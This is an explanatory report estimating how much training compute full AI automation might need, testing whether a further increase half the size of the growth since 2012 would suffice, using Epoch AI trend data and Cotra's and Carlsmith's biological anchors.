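# Compute requirements for full AI automation: would half of past compute scaling be enough?

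## What does it mean to ask whether half of past compute scaling would suffice?

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer tunes these parameters until the network does well on examples. The tuning takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and researchers call this amount compute. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet drew wide attention to neural networks, the compute used for the largest systems has grown by at least nine powers of ten. Over the same period, AI systems have gone from labelling photographs to holding conversations and writing software. Several researchers have tried to estimate the compute requirement for full automation, which is the amount of compute at which AI could do all the work that people are paid for, given the algorithms of a stated year.

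Those estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. One way to assess them is to test the hypothesis that a further increase in compute half as large as the one since 2012 would be enough. This hypothesis has no standard statement in the literature and no particular advocate. Both "half" and "enough" need to be defined before it can be tested.

### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points, such as 2.5 × 1.3. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second, and it relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. The H100, the Nvidia chip that served as the benchmark when Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) published *GATE*, a model of AI's effect on the economy, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip running flat out gets through roughly 3 ×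 10^22 FLOP in a year. (The distinction is easy to lose. A footnote in *GATE* itself glosses FLOP as a rate.)

Running 10,000 of these chips for 100 days at peak speed would produce 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Large training runs reach only 30–50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, because moving data takes time. At 40%, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a realistic size, since Epoch AI, in the documentation for the GATE model, put the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

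An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Three OOMs are a factor of 1,000, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. OOMs are convenient because you can add them instead of multiplying factors. For example, spending 100 times more on chips that provide 10 times more compute per dollar buys 2 + 1 = 3 OOMs more compute.

Developers use training compute once, to produce a model's parameters, which they can then copy at almost no cost. Inference compute is used every time the finished model runs. Suppose one copy of a model, doing the work of one office employee, keeps one H100 busy around the clock. A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then use as much compute as running about 1,700 copies for a year. Running a million copies for a year would use about 600 times as much compute as the training run.

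Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute, within limits. A model that generates many answers and keeps the best one often performs like a model from a larger training run. In *GATE*'s worked example, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference compute does as well as one trained with 10^31 FLOP. This substitution stops working after a few orders of magnitude, so extra inference can't make up the difference when a model is much too small for a task.

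Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Studies of image recognition and language models have found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 8 to 16 months. At one halving a year, a result that took 10^24 FLOP in 2020 would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2025.

Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth into one number by multiplying physical compute by the algorithmic gain since some base year, which must be stated for the number to be meaningful. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example that one FLOP on 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP on 2020 software. A run of 10^26 physical FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^27 effective FLOP on a 2020 base.

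The number is crude even with the base year. A new method might cut the compute needed by a factor of two in a small network and by a factor of ten in a huge one. Some methods, such as distillation (training a small model to copy a large one), greatly reduce the compute needed for existing abilities but do little to create new ones. Erdil and colleagues concede both points but use the measure anyway, for want of a better one. The published rates may also overstate general progress, because some of the progress on a standard test like ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, may come from tricks that work only on ImageNet.

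### Half of what?

Suppose, in round numbers, that training compute has grown by ten orders of magnitude (OOMs), from 10^17 to 10^27 FLOP. Half of that scaling is five OOMs, so scaling half as much again would take training compute from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP, 100,000 times the largest run so far. The word "half" makes this increase sound misleadingly small. It refers to half the OOMs, not half the growth factor. Halving the growth factor from ten billion to five billion would still leave 9.7 OOMs, because it only undoes the last doubling.

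The logarithmic scale is still the sensible one. An extra 10^22 FLOP would double a training run of 10^22 FLOP but make no visible difference to one of 10^27. A model's performance seems to depend on the multiple by which compute grows, which is why estimates of compute requirements are given in OOMs. Whether each tenfold increase produces an equally useful gain in ability is an empirical question.

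What counts as half also depends on whether we measure physical or effective compute. On the round numbers above, physical compute grew by 10 OOMs, half of which is five. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed every year from 2012 to 2026, those 14 halvings added about 4.2 OOMs, for an effective growth of 14.2 OOMs, half of which is about 7. At one halving every eight months, algorithms would have added 6.3 OOMs, and half of the total would be about 8.

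Seven OOMs of effective compute may be no harder to reach than five OOMs of physical compute, because better algorithms supply part of the seven. Suppose physical compute grows by five OOMs over ten years, while better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result each year. Effective compute then grows by eight OOMs, compared with five if algorithms had not improved. A claim that five more OOMs of physical compute would be enough therefore has to specify which algorithms it assumes, since they make a 1,000-fold difference in this example.

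The threshold also depends on the starting point. Davidson, writing in 2023, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP as the largest run to date, and five more orders of magnitude (OOMs) lead to 3 × 10^29. Five OOMs from Epoch AI's figure for the start of 2025 lead to 5 × 10^30, more than ten times as much. If the claim has no date, its threshold also rises faster than the largest run. Suppose past growth is eight OOMs, so the threshold is four OOMs above the largest run. If the largest run grows by two OOMs over the next few years, past growth becomes ten OOMs and the threshold is five OOMs above the new largest run, three OOMs higher than before. An undated claim could therefore avoid being refuted simply because its threshold keeps rising.

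Published estimates contain a similar error about the base year for algorithms. Davidson's median requirement of 10^36 FLOP explicitly assumes 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI took the default requirement in GATE, 10^36.5, from a 2020 study by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, yet it counts effective FLOP from 2025. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, which amounts to about 1.1 OOMs over five years, so the default looks too high by about that much. The error is small compared with the stated uncertainty, which runs from 10^33 to 10^41, but not compared with a "half" of five OOMs.

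The GATE documentation gives a "FLOP gap fraction" of 55%. This is the share of the remaining distance to full automation, in orders of magnitude of compute, over which more compute automates more tasks. It is unrelated to how much compute has grown since 2012, though it is easy to mistake for a claim about half of past scaling.

### Enough for what?

The traditional endpoint for AI progress is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do everything a human can. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* objects that this definition leaves open whether the system must match the median person, the top tenth or everybody, and that a collection of narrow programs might transform the economy before any single general system exists. Most of the estimates in the following chapters therefore measure progress by tasks, though they don't all count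 the same ones.

Davidson counts cognitive tasks, defined broadly as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes all of an accountant's work, and also the part of a plumber's work that involves making sense of what the plumber sees. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also restrict their baseline model to cognitive tasks, which they divide much more finely than ordinary job descriptions do.

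Remote work is a narrower target. According to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, nearly 40% of jobs in the United States can be done entirely remotely, and these jobs account for a disproportionately large share of output. AI that did all of them would have an enormous effect on the economy, but people would still do both the mental and physical work of jobs such as plumbing.

The widest target, which the GATE model uses, is all paid work, including physical work. The model lets software without a body replace labour in every task, though in practice the software would need robots and other equipment. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI attributes some unrealistic results to this assumption, such as the model economy immediately putting 20% of world output into AI. A compute requirement for "all tasks" that leaves out the machines is best read as a requirement for the thinking part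 of those tasks.

Automating all tasks could also take far more compute than automating most of them. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs four OOMs more effective training compute than AI able to do 20% of them (weighted by their economic value in 2020), with one to eight OOMs plausible. Four OOMs is most of the five the proposition allows. Two people who agree on every fact about compute could therefore still disagree about the proposition if one means automating 20% of these tasks and the other means automating all of them.

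Davidson distinguishes between whether AI can do a task and whether it can replace everyone doing it. AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to software and workflow, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. It can "readily automate" the task only if there is also enough inference compute to run a copy for every person now doing it. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so a company could finish training a fully capable system and have enough chips to replace only a small fraction of them.

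The AI might go unused even if there were enough chips to run it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists several reasons: governments may forbid it in courtrooms or hospitals, developers may fail to make it reliable enough to work without supervision, and customers may want a human. For example, people still pay to watch chess grandmasters, though programs have long been able to beat them all. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such obstacles would hold back the economy as a whole for long. But more training compute can't remove a legal ban, so a compute requirement can only concern what AI is able to do.

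Below, "full automation" means AI that can do all the cognitive tasks people are paid to do. Some sources define it as automating most tasks, or remote jobs, or physical work too, and these differences can change the compute estimate by several orders of magnitude (OOMs).

### The assumption underneath

The question rests on the compute-centric assumption that some amount of compute would be enough for full automation. Davidson's report assumes that if experts in 2020 had received a vast amount of compute and two to five years to experiment with it, they could have trained AGI with the ideas of the time, and that later algorithms only reduce the amount needed. Epoch AI assumes more loosely that "any task ultimately becomes automatable once sufficient compute and innovations accumulate". It also notes that AI researchers and economists often disagree about whether every valuable task can be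 automated at all.

The looser wording is safer but less useful, because no observation could count against it. If a task still hasn't been automated, one can always reply that the innovations haven't accumulated yet. Davidson's wording at least specifies a quantity of FLOP at a given date, and a claim about five orders of magnitude needs something of that kind.

There is a decent case that compute drives AI progress. Researchers who expected progress to come from better theories of intelligence have repeatedly seen simple methods overtake their approaches once compute became cheap enough. Algorithmic progress may itself depend on compute, since new methods need experiments and some only work at scale. As evidence, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework* cites chess engines and programs for logic and optimisation problems, where better algorithms and better hardware have contributed about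 equally to progress. That would be an odd coincidence if the two were unrelated. The article recommends holding the conclusion only tentatively, which seems right, since the similar contributions are consistent with algorithmic progress depending on compute but don't prove it.

Data is the most obvious gap, and Davidson's framework and the GATE model both list its omission as a limitation. *GATE* adds that the omission could make the model's timelines too optimistic, since public training data may run out. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework* projects that there is enough internet data, though of low quality, to keep up current growth until at least 2030, and that compute may be able to generate more. This is less reassuring for work that leaves little written record. Nobody has measured well how far skill learned in simulation carries over to a real robot, and if it carries over poorly,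 extra FLOP would not automate the task. Davidson also sets aside the possibility that full automation needs a new paradigm rather than improved and scaled-up versions of present methods. For any task that does need one, no finite amount of compute is enough with present methods, so neither half nor all of past scaling would suffice.

A more mundane difficulty is the size of a single training run. Training makes many small updates in a fixed order, so adding chips speeds up each update but can't make them all happen at once. Erdil and colleagues cite an analysis that found the resulting delays severely limiting somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Five orders of magnitude above the largest run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^30 FLOP, which is inside that range.

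## How much has AI compute grown, and how much is half of that?

Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012. As of late 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate is GPT-6 Astra's, at nearly 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI released the model that September. Training compute has therefore grown about two-billion-fold, or 9.3 OOMs. Half of that is just under 4.7 OOMs, which would bring training compute from 10^27 to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

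The inputs to this calculation are unreliable. The Astra figure comes from Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), a translation of a New York Times piece. It is an outside estimate, because the large AI companies don't disclose how they train their systems. The answer also depends on which early run you start from and whether you count better algorithms. Any of these can move the threshold by more than a factor of ten.

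### Estimating a run from the outside

If a developer reports its hardware, you can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach. *Estimation*, the methods page for Epoch AI's database of models, includes the example of ImageGPT, an image generator that OpenAI trained in 2020. Training took about 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 30% of peak speed and 86,400 seconds per day, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

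If the developer describes the network and the data instead, you can count the arithmetic operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Training also works backwards through the network to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. The original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, needed 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP to process a token once. Tripling that to include the backward step and multiplying by the 7.5 billion tokens it processed in training gives 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method where it has the details, because it doesn't require guessing how busy the chips were.

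For most leading models since 2023, outsiders have neither kind of detail. Epoch AI sometimes estimates their compute from test scores instead. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's scores. When Epoch AI tested the method on several models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and by up to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the real figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, because their scores come partly from inference compute. The estimates also can't be used as evidence of how scores depend on compute, because the method already assumes that relationship.

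Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" if they could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of about 30. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Epoch AI's published lists also differ. One puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and another at 2.1 × 10^26, more than three times as much. Estimates differ even for GPT-2, from 2019, which Internazionale puts at 5 × 10^21 FLOP and Epoch AI at 1.9 × 10^21.

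The reported number of chips used to train Astra allows a rough check on the estimate of 10^27 FLOP. PC Gamer reported Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang as saying that OpenAI used 100,000 Nvidia chips. If these were H100s running at 40% of peak, training would have taken more than nine months. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are roughly 2.5 times as fast, so they would have taken a little under four months, which is plausible. The estimate is therefore probably not off by a factor of ten, though an error of a factor of two or three would not be surprising.

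### Growth per year, and where it came from

Epoch AI fitted a trend line to 428 notable models released since 2010 and found that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. (The headline of the same analysis gives 4.4.) For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, gives 5-fold a year, or 0.7 OOMs. A straight line from AlexNet to Astra gives 4.7-fold a year over 14 years. These figures agree well, but they are hardly independent, since most of them rely on Epoch AI's database.

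The growth was uneven. By September 2016 Google had trained a translation system, GNMT, with 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so more than four of the 9.3 OOMs came in the first four years. Recent growth looks slow. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI at one point called it the largest known run. Astra came 14 months later and used twice as much, but the trend would have predicted more than six times as much. Growth also looks slow among OpenAI's own models. Astra used about 48 times the compute of GPT-4, a model three and a half years older, which is 3-fold growth a year.

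This may be a real slowdown, or there may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about. Anthropic and Google don't publish the compute of their largest runs, and either may already have passed 10^27, so the largest publicly estimated run is only a lower bound on the largest run. SpaceX said in a May 2026 filing, quoted in Willison (2026), that the next Grok model was in training at Colossus II, a data centre in Memphis.

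Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI breakdown of growth in training compute for large models since 2018, in which the number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 42% of the growth, longer runs for 32% and faster chips for 26%. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also names bigger clusters of chips as the most significant driver. Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of only about 3.6-fold a year, short of the 4.4- to 5-fold total that Epoch AI reports. The gap may come from different samples of models or from chips spending less time idle.

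Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and better chip performance per dollar accounts for the rest. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured 5-fold.

Longer training runs are the source of compute growth with the most obvious limit. If runs last 100 days and get 1.5 times longer each year, within five years they will last more than two years. Epoch AI notes that an end to this trend could slow compute growth after 2027 unless developers add chips faster, which depends on money and chip production.

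### Measuring better algorithms

The halving times of 8 to 16 months for algorithmic progress come from two studies. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its accuracy on ImageNet, a halving about every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted curves to more than 200 published results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

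A 16-month halving time is equivalent to 0.23 OOMs a year, and an 8-month halving time to 0.45. The usual shorthand of 0.4 OOMs a year is near the fast end of this range. Over the 11 years that Ho and colleagues studied, that rate compounds to a gain of roughly 22,000-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that 22,000-fold gain. They removed known innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency fell. These innovations, together with others from the literature, accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. The researchers found that most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time and carries a running memory, with Transformers, whose advantage grows with model size. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of about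 7,000-fold.

A simplified example shows how far off a single multiplier can be. Suppose two methods are equally good at 10^18 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in scale doubles the new method's advantage. The new method is then better by a factor of 64 at 10^24 FLOP and 512 at 10^27, but a test on a small model would show no improvement. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore depend on the scale, and no one has measured it at 10^31 FLOP. The next big innovation might show no benefit in small experiments and help only in runs that few companies can afford.

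Epoch AI reports that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Those prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition, so they don't measure algorithms alone, but a hundredfold range is hard to summarise in one number. Epoch AI's dashboard lists software efficiency among the causes of AI progress without giving a rate for it.

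### Taking half

In April 2025, a back-of-the-envelope version of the calculation would have put the threshold between about 2 × 10^30 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Compute had grown by nine to ten OOMs since 2012, and the threshold comes from scaling up the 5 × 10^25 FLOP run from the start of the year by half of that, or 4.5 to 5 OOMs.

Those inputs are inconsistent. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is only 8.0 OOMs above AlexNet, so half of the growth was 4.0 OOMs and the threshold was 5 × 10^29 FLOP. Getting near nine OOMs by April 2025 requires using Grok 3, which xAI released that February and Epoch AI estimates at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 is 8.9 OOMs above AlexNet, so half of the growth is 4.4 OOMs and the threshold becomes 10^31 FLOP. Combining the growth between one pair of runs with the end point of another changes the result here by up to a factor of ten.

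With Astra as the end point, the steps are:

1. Divide the largest run by the first: 10^27 ÷ (4.7 × 10^17) is about 2.1 × 10^9.
2. Take the logarithm to get the growth, 9.3 OOMs.
3. Halve it, to get 4.66 OOMs, a factor of about 46,000.
4. Multiply the largest run by that factor: 10^27 × 46,000 = 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP.

With Grok 4 as the end point, the growth is 9.0 OOMs, half is 4.5 and the threshold is 1.6 × 10^31.

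The four steps combine into the formula L × √(L/S) for the threshold, where S is the compute used by the starting run and L is the compute used by the largest run. L appears twice, so errors in it are magnified. If the estimate of Astra's compute is off by a factor of three in either direction, the threshold changes by a factor of about five, to between 9 × 10^30 and 2.4 × 10^32. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the threshold is off by a factor of 32. An error in AlexNet's figure matters much less because the square root shrinks it.

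The choice of starting run matters more than any of these errors. The table keeps Astra as the end point and varies only the starting run, using Epoch AI's estimates for the early runs.

| Starting run | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth to 10^27 (OOMs) | Half (OOMs) | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vision network on the list, May 2010 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 1.7 × 10^33 |
| Largest run of 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 1.4 × 10^32 |
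| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 4.6 × 10^31 |
| GNMT, 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 × 10^29 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 × 10^28 |

Even with a mid-2018 start, the starting amount of compute is ambiguous. GPT-1, released that June, took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP to train, but an image-recognition network from the month before took 8.7 × 10^21. Starting from GPT-1 gives a threshold 22 times higher than starting from the image network.

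AlexNet is a reasonable starting point because it was when researchers began to use much more compute to train neural networks, but the difficulty of automating work doesn't depend on what happened in 2012. The same 4.7 OOMs are half of the growth since AlexNet and 1.3 times the growth since GPT-3. "Half of past scaling" is better understood as a memorable name for a threshold near 5 × 10^31 FLOP than as a reason to think that threshold is right.

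For effective compute, fourteen years of algorithmic progress add 3.2 OOMs at one halving every 16 months, 5.6 at the usual 0.4 a year and 6.3 at one halving every 8 months. Total effective growth since AlexNet is then 12.5, 14.9 or 15.6 OOMs, and half of it is 6.2, 7.5 or 7.8. From Astra, these lead to about 2 × 10^33, 3 × 10^34 or 7 × 10^34 effective FLOP, counted with 2026 algorithms. (If the small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues are the right measure, the algorithmic part is under 2 OOMs up to 2023, and the half falls below 6 unless progress has since been faster.)

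In the middle case, 4.7 of the 7.5 OOMs come from physical compute and 2.8 from algorithms, which would have to improve by a factor of about 600. If full automation needed 10^33 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, the proposition would fail by more than an OOM for physical compute with today's methods, but hold with more than an OOM to spare for effective compute.

### What counts as training

Until about 2024, nearly all the compute used to train a language model went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then began to use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Epoch AI's database counts pretraining in a model's total but lists fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) in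 a separate column, and it classifies each phase partly by how developers describe it. Two training runs that used the same amount of compute could therefore have different totals in the database.

Grok 4 shows how much this can matter. An ambiguous slide from its launch suggests that xAI spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. If the 5 × 10^26 FLOP split evenly, counting pretraining alone would give 2.5 × 10^26 and lower the threshold from 1.6 × 10^31 to about 6 × 10^30. But the slide probably compared chip time rather than FLOP, and an even split of chip time may not be an even split of FLOP. Much of reinforcement learning is generating text one token at a time, which chips do at a lower fraction of their peak speed. Epoch AI says that its Grok 4 figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

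The largest training run is also no longer a good guide to which model is best. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, which expected the company to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the later stages of training. Astra, which used several times as much compute as GPT-4.5, fits that expectation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

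Training figures leave out the inference compute that reasoning models use to answer questions. In the GATE example, 100 times the usual inference compute is equivalent to about one OOM of training compute. If the leading models of 2026 use 100 times more inference compute on each hard question than those of 2020 did, past growth is about one OOM larger than the growth in training compute alone, and half of past growth is about 0.5 OOMs larger. Nobody outside the companies knows the real multiple, and it varies by question.

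Epoch AI's training figures also leave out experiments, because they cover only the final run. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. OpenAI's spending on research compute was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller. If a company today does five FLOP of experiments for every FLOP of the final run, and the AlexNet team did none, then counting experiments raises the growth since 2012 by 0.8 OOMs. The AlexNet team surely ran some, so the correction at that five-to-one ratio is smaller.

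## What do the human brain and evolution suggest about the computation needed?

To test the threshold near 5 × 10^31 FLOP, we need an estimate of the compute requirement that doesn't come from the history of AI training. The human brain is an obvious candidate for the basis of such an estimate, since it is the only system known to do all the thinking that people are paid for. Two Open Philanthropy reports from 2020 took this approach. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used that figure to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system. Davidson's figure of 10^36 FLOP derives from this work.

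### Matching a brain

A brain has about 10^11 neurons, cells that send each other electrical pulses called spikes through 10^14 to 10^15 junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" estimates the FLOP/s needed to reproduce this signalling. Each neuron spikes about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks this range probably also covers the changes involved in learning, though that is less certain.

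The hard question is how much biological detail matters. A useful model of a neuron has to send the right signals to other neurons, but it can leave out any process inside the cell that doesn't affect those signals. Nobody knows exactly which processes can be left out.

The functional method starts from a program that already does part of the brain's job. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to match them. In Carlsmith's middle case, this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, and fully replacing that 1% would take 100 times the classifier's computation. If the visual cortex holds 3% of the brain's neurons, the whole brain would need 10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.01 × 0.03), or about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This falls within the mechanistic range, but Carlsmith calls the two middle-case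 adjustments "very made-up". Estimates that scale up from recent neural-network models of the retina are higher, and Carlsmith gives them little weight.

The limit method uses physics to look for an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. A brain runs on about 20 watts. An ideal computer with the same power could perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^21 if each erased eight. The true requirement could be higher, because the brain may not work through anything like FLOP, and in theory a computation can erase very few bits. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that it is far lower than these figures. Carlsmith also describes a communication method, which would infer computation from how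 fast information moves around the brain, but didn't vet any estimates based on it.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Carlsmith drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, but the way Carlsmith found these experts may have favoured people who give low estimates.

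An amount of computation can be enough without being necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you have seen only one. The number of bricks in that bridge would be enough for a new one, but a better design might use far fewer.

The peak speed of a single H100 is also about 10^15 FLOP/s. But this comparison leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, and it covers only running a system. Training takes far more computation. For example, one image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train.

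### Anchors for training

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, which is close to full automation. The estimates assume that researchers have 2020 methods and a few years to design the training run. Each estimate starts from a biological quantity, which Cotra calls an anchor.

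The lifetime anchor is the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. Cotra takes a billion seconds, about 32 years, as the time from birth to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

GPT-4 probably used about 20 times as much computation. But Cotra expected that more than 10^24 would be needed, and put the median for this anchor 1,000 times higher, at 10^27. AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, was trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a feel for faces or how objects move.

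For the neural-network anchors, Cotra asks what it would take to train a present-style network about as big as a brain. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per second of running × seconds per training example × number of examples.

Cotra sets the running speed at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain figure, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Existing networks running at human speed do very roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per second, so this model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. The number of training examples follows from a scaling law for existing models, in which bigger models need more data. As a rough approximation of that law, suppose the model needs one example per parameter.

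The length of an example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, was her biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how long the model has to act, at human speed, before it gets useful feedback. Predicting the next word takes about a second. Learning to run a research project might take months. With one example per parameter, the totals are:

- 3 seconds: 10^16 × 3 × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^31 FLOP
- an hour: 10^16 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^34 FLOP
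- a year: 10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^38 FLOP

These reproduce the spread of Cotra's own medians, from about 10^31 to about 10^38. The horizon accounts for the entire seven-OOM difference. Cotra thought that networks trained on short examples could already take over more than 5% of paid work, such as customer service calls. The case for long horizons is that people can learn new skills quickly, and evolution may have needed whole lifetimes of feedback to produce that ability.

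The genome anchor still assumes a brain-sized amount of compute to run the model and a long horizon, but it replaces 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, on the theory that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than all possible brains. With an average horizon of about five years and one example per parameter, this gives roughly 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact network. She also pointed out that, if the theory were right, a few million dollars should have been enough in 2020 to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do, and nobody had done so.

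The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Most of the animals alive at any time are tiny. Cotra takes a typical population of 10^21 creatures, each with a nervous system like that of a nematode (a microscopic worm), which she puts at about 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

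All the human brains alive today add up to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a little less than the worms' 10^25, and humans did not exist for nearly all of evolutionary history.

### One distribution, with a median near 10^36

Cotra gave each anchor a broad probability distribution and a weight. The genome and medium-horizon figures in the table are based on the simplifying assumption of one example per parameter.

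| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (hours to days) | 10^34 to 3 × 10^35 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (months to years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | above 10^41 | 10% |

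Cotra acknowledges that the weights are judgement calls. She also assigned zero probability to needing less than 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and discounted levels between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller discounts at higher levels. She reasoned that AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, so if a somewhat larger run could transform the economy, some company would probably have done it.

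Summed from the top of the table, the weights pass 50% in the medium-horizon row, which suggests a median near 10^35. Davidson's median is 10^36, but it comes from the same distribution, so it doesn't independently confirm Cotra's estimate. The difference between the two medians could come from the width of the underlying distributions, which a table of single values leaves out.

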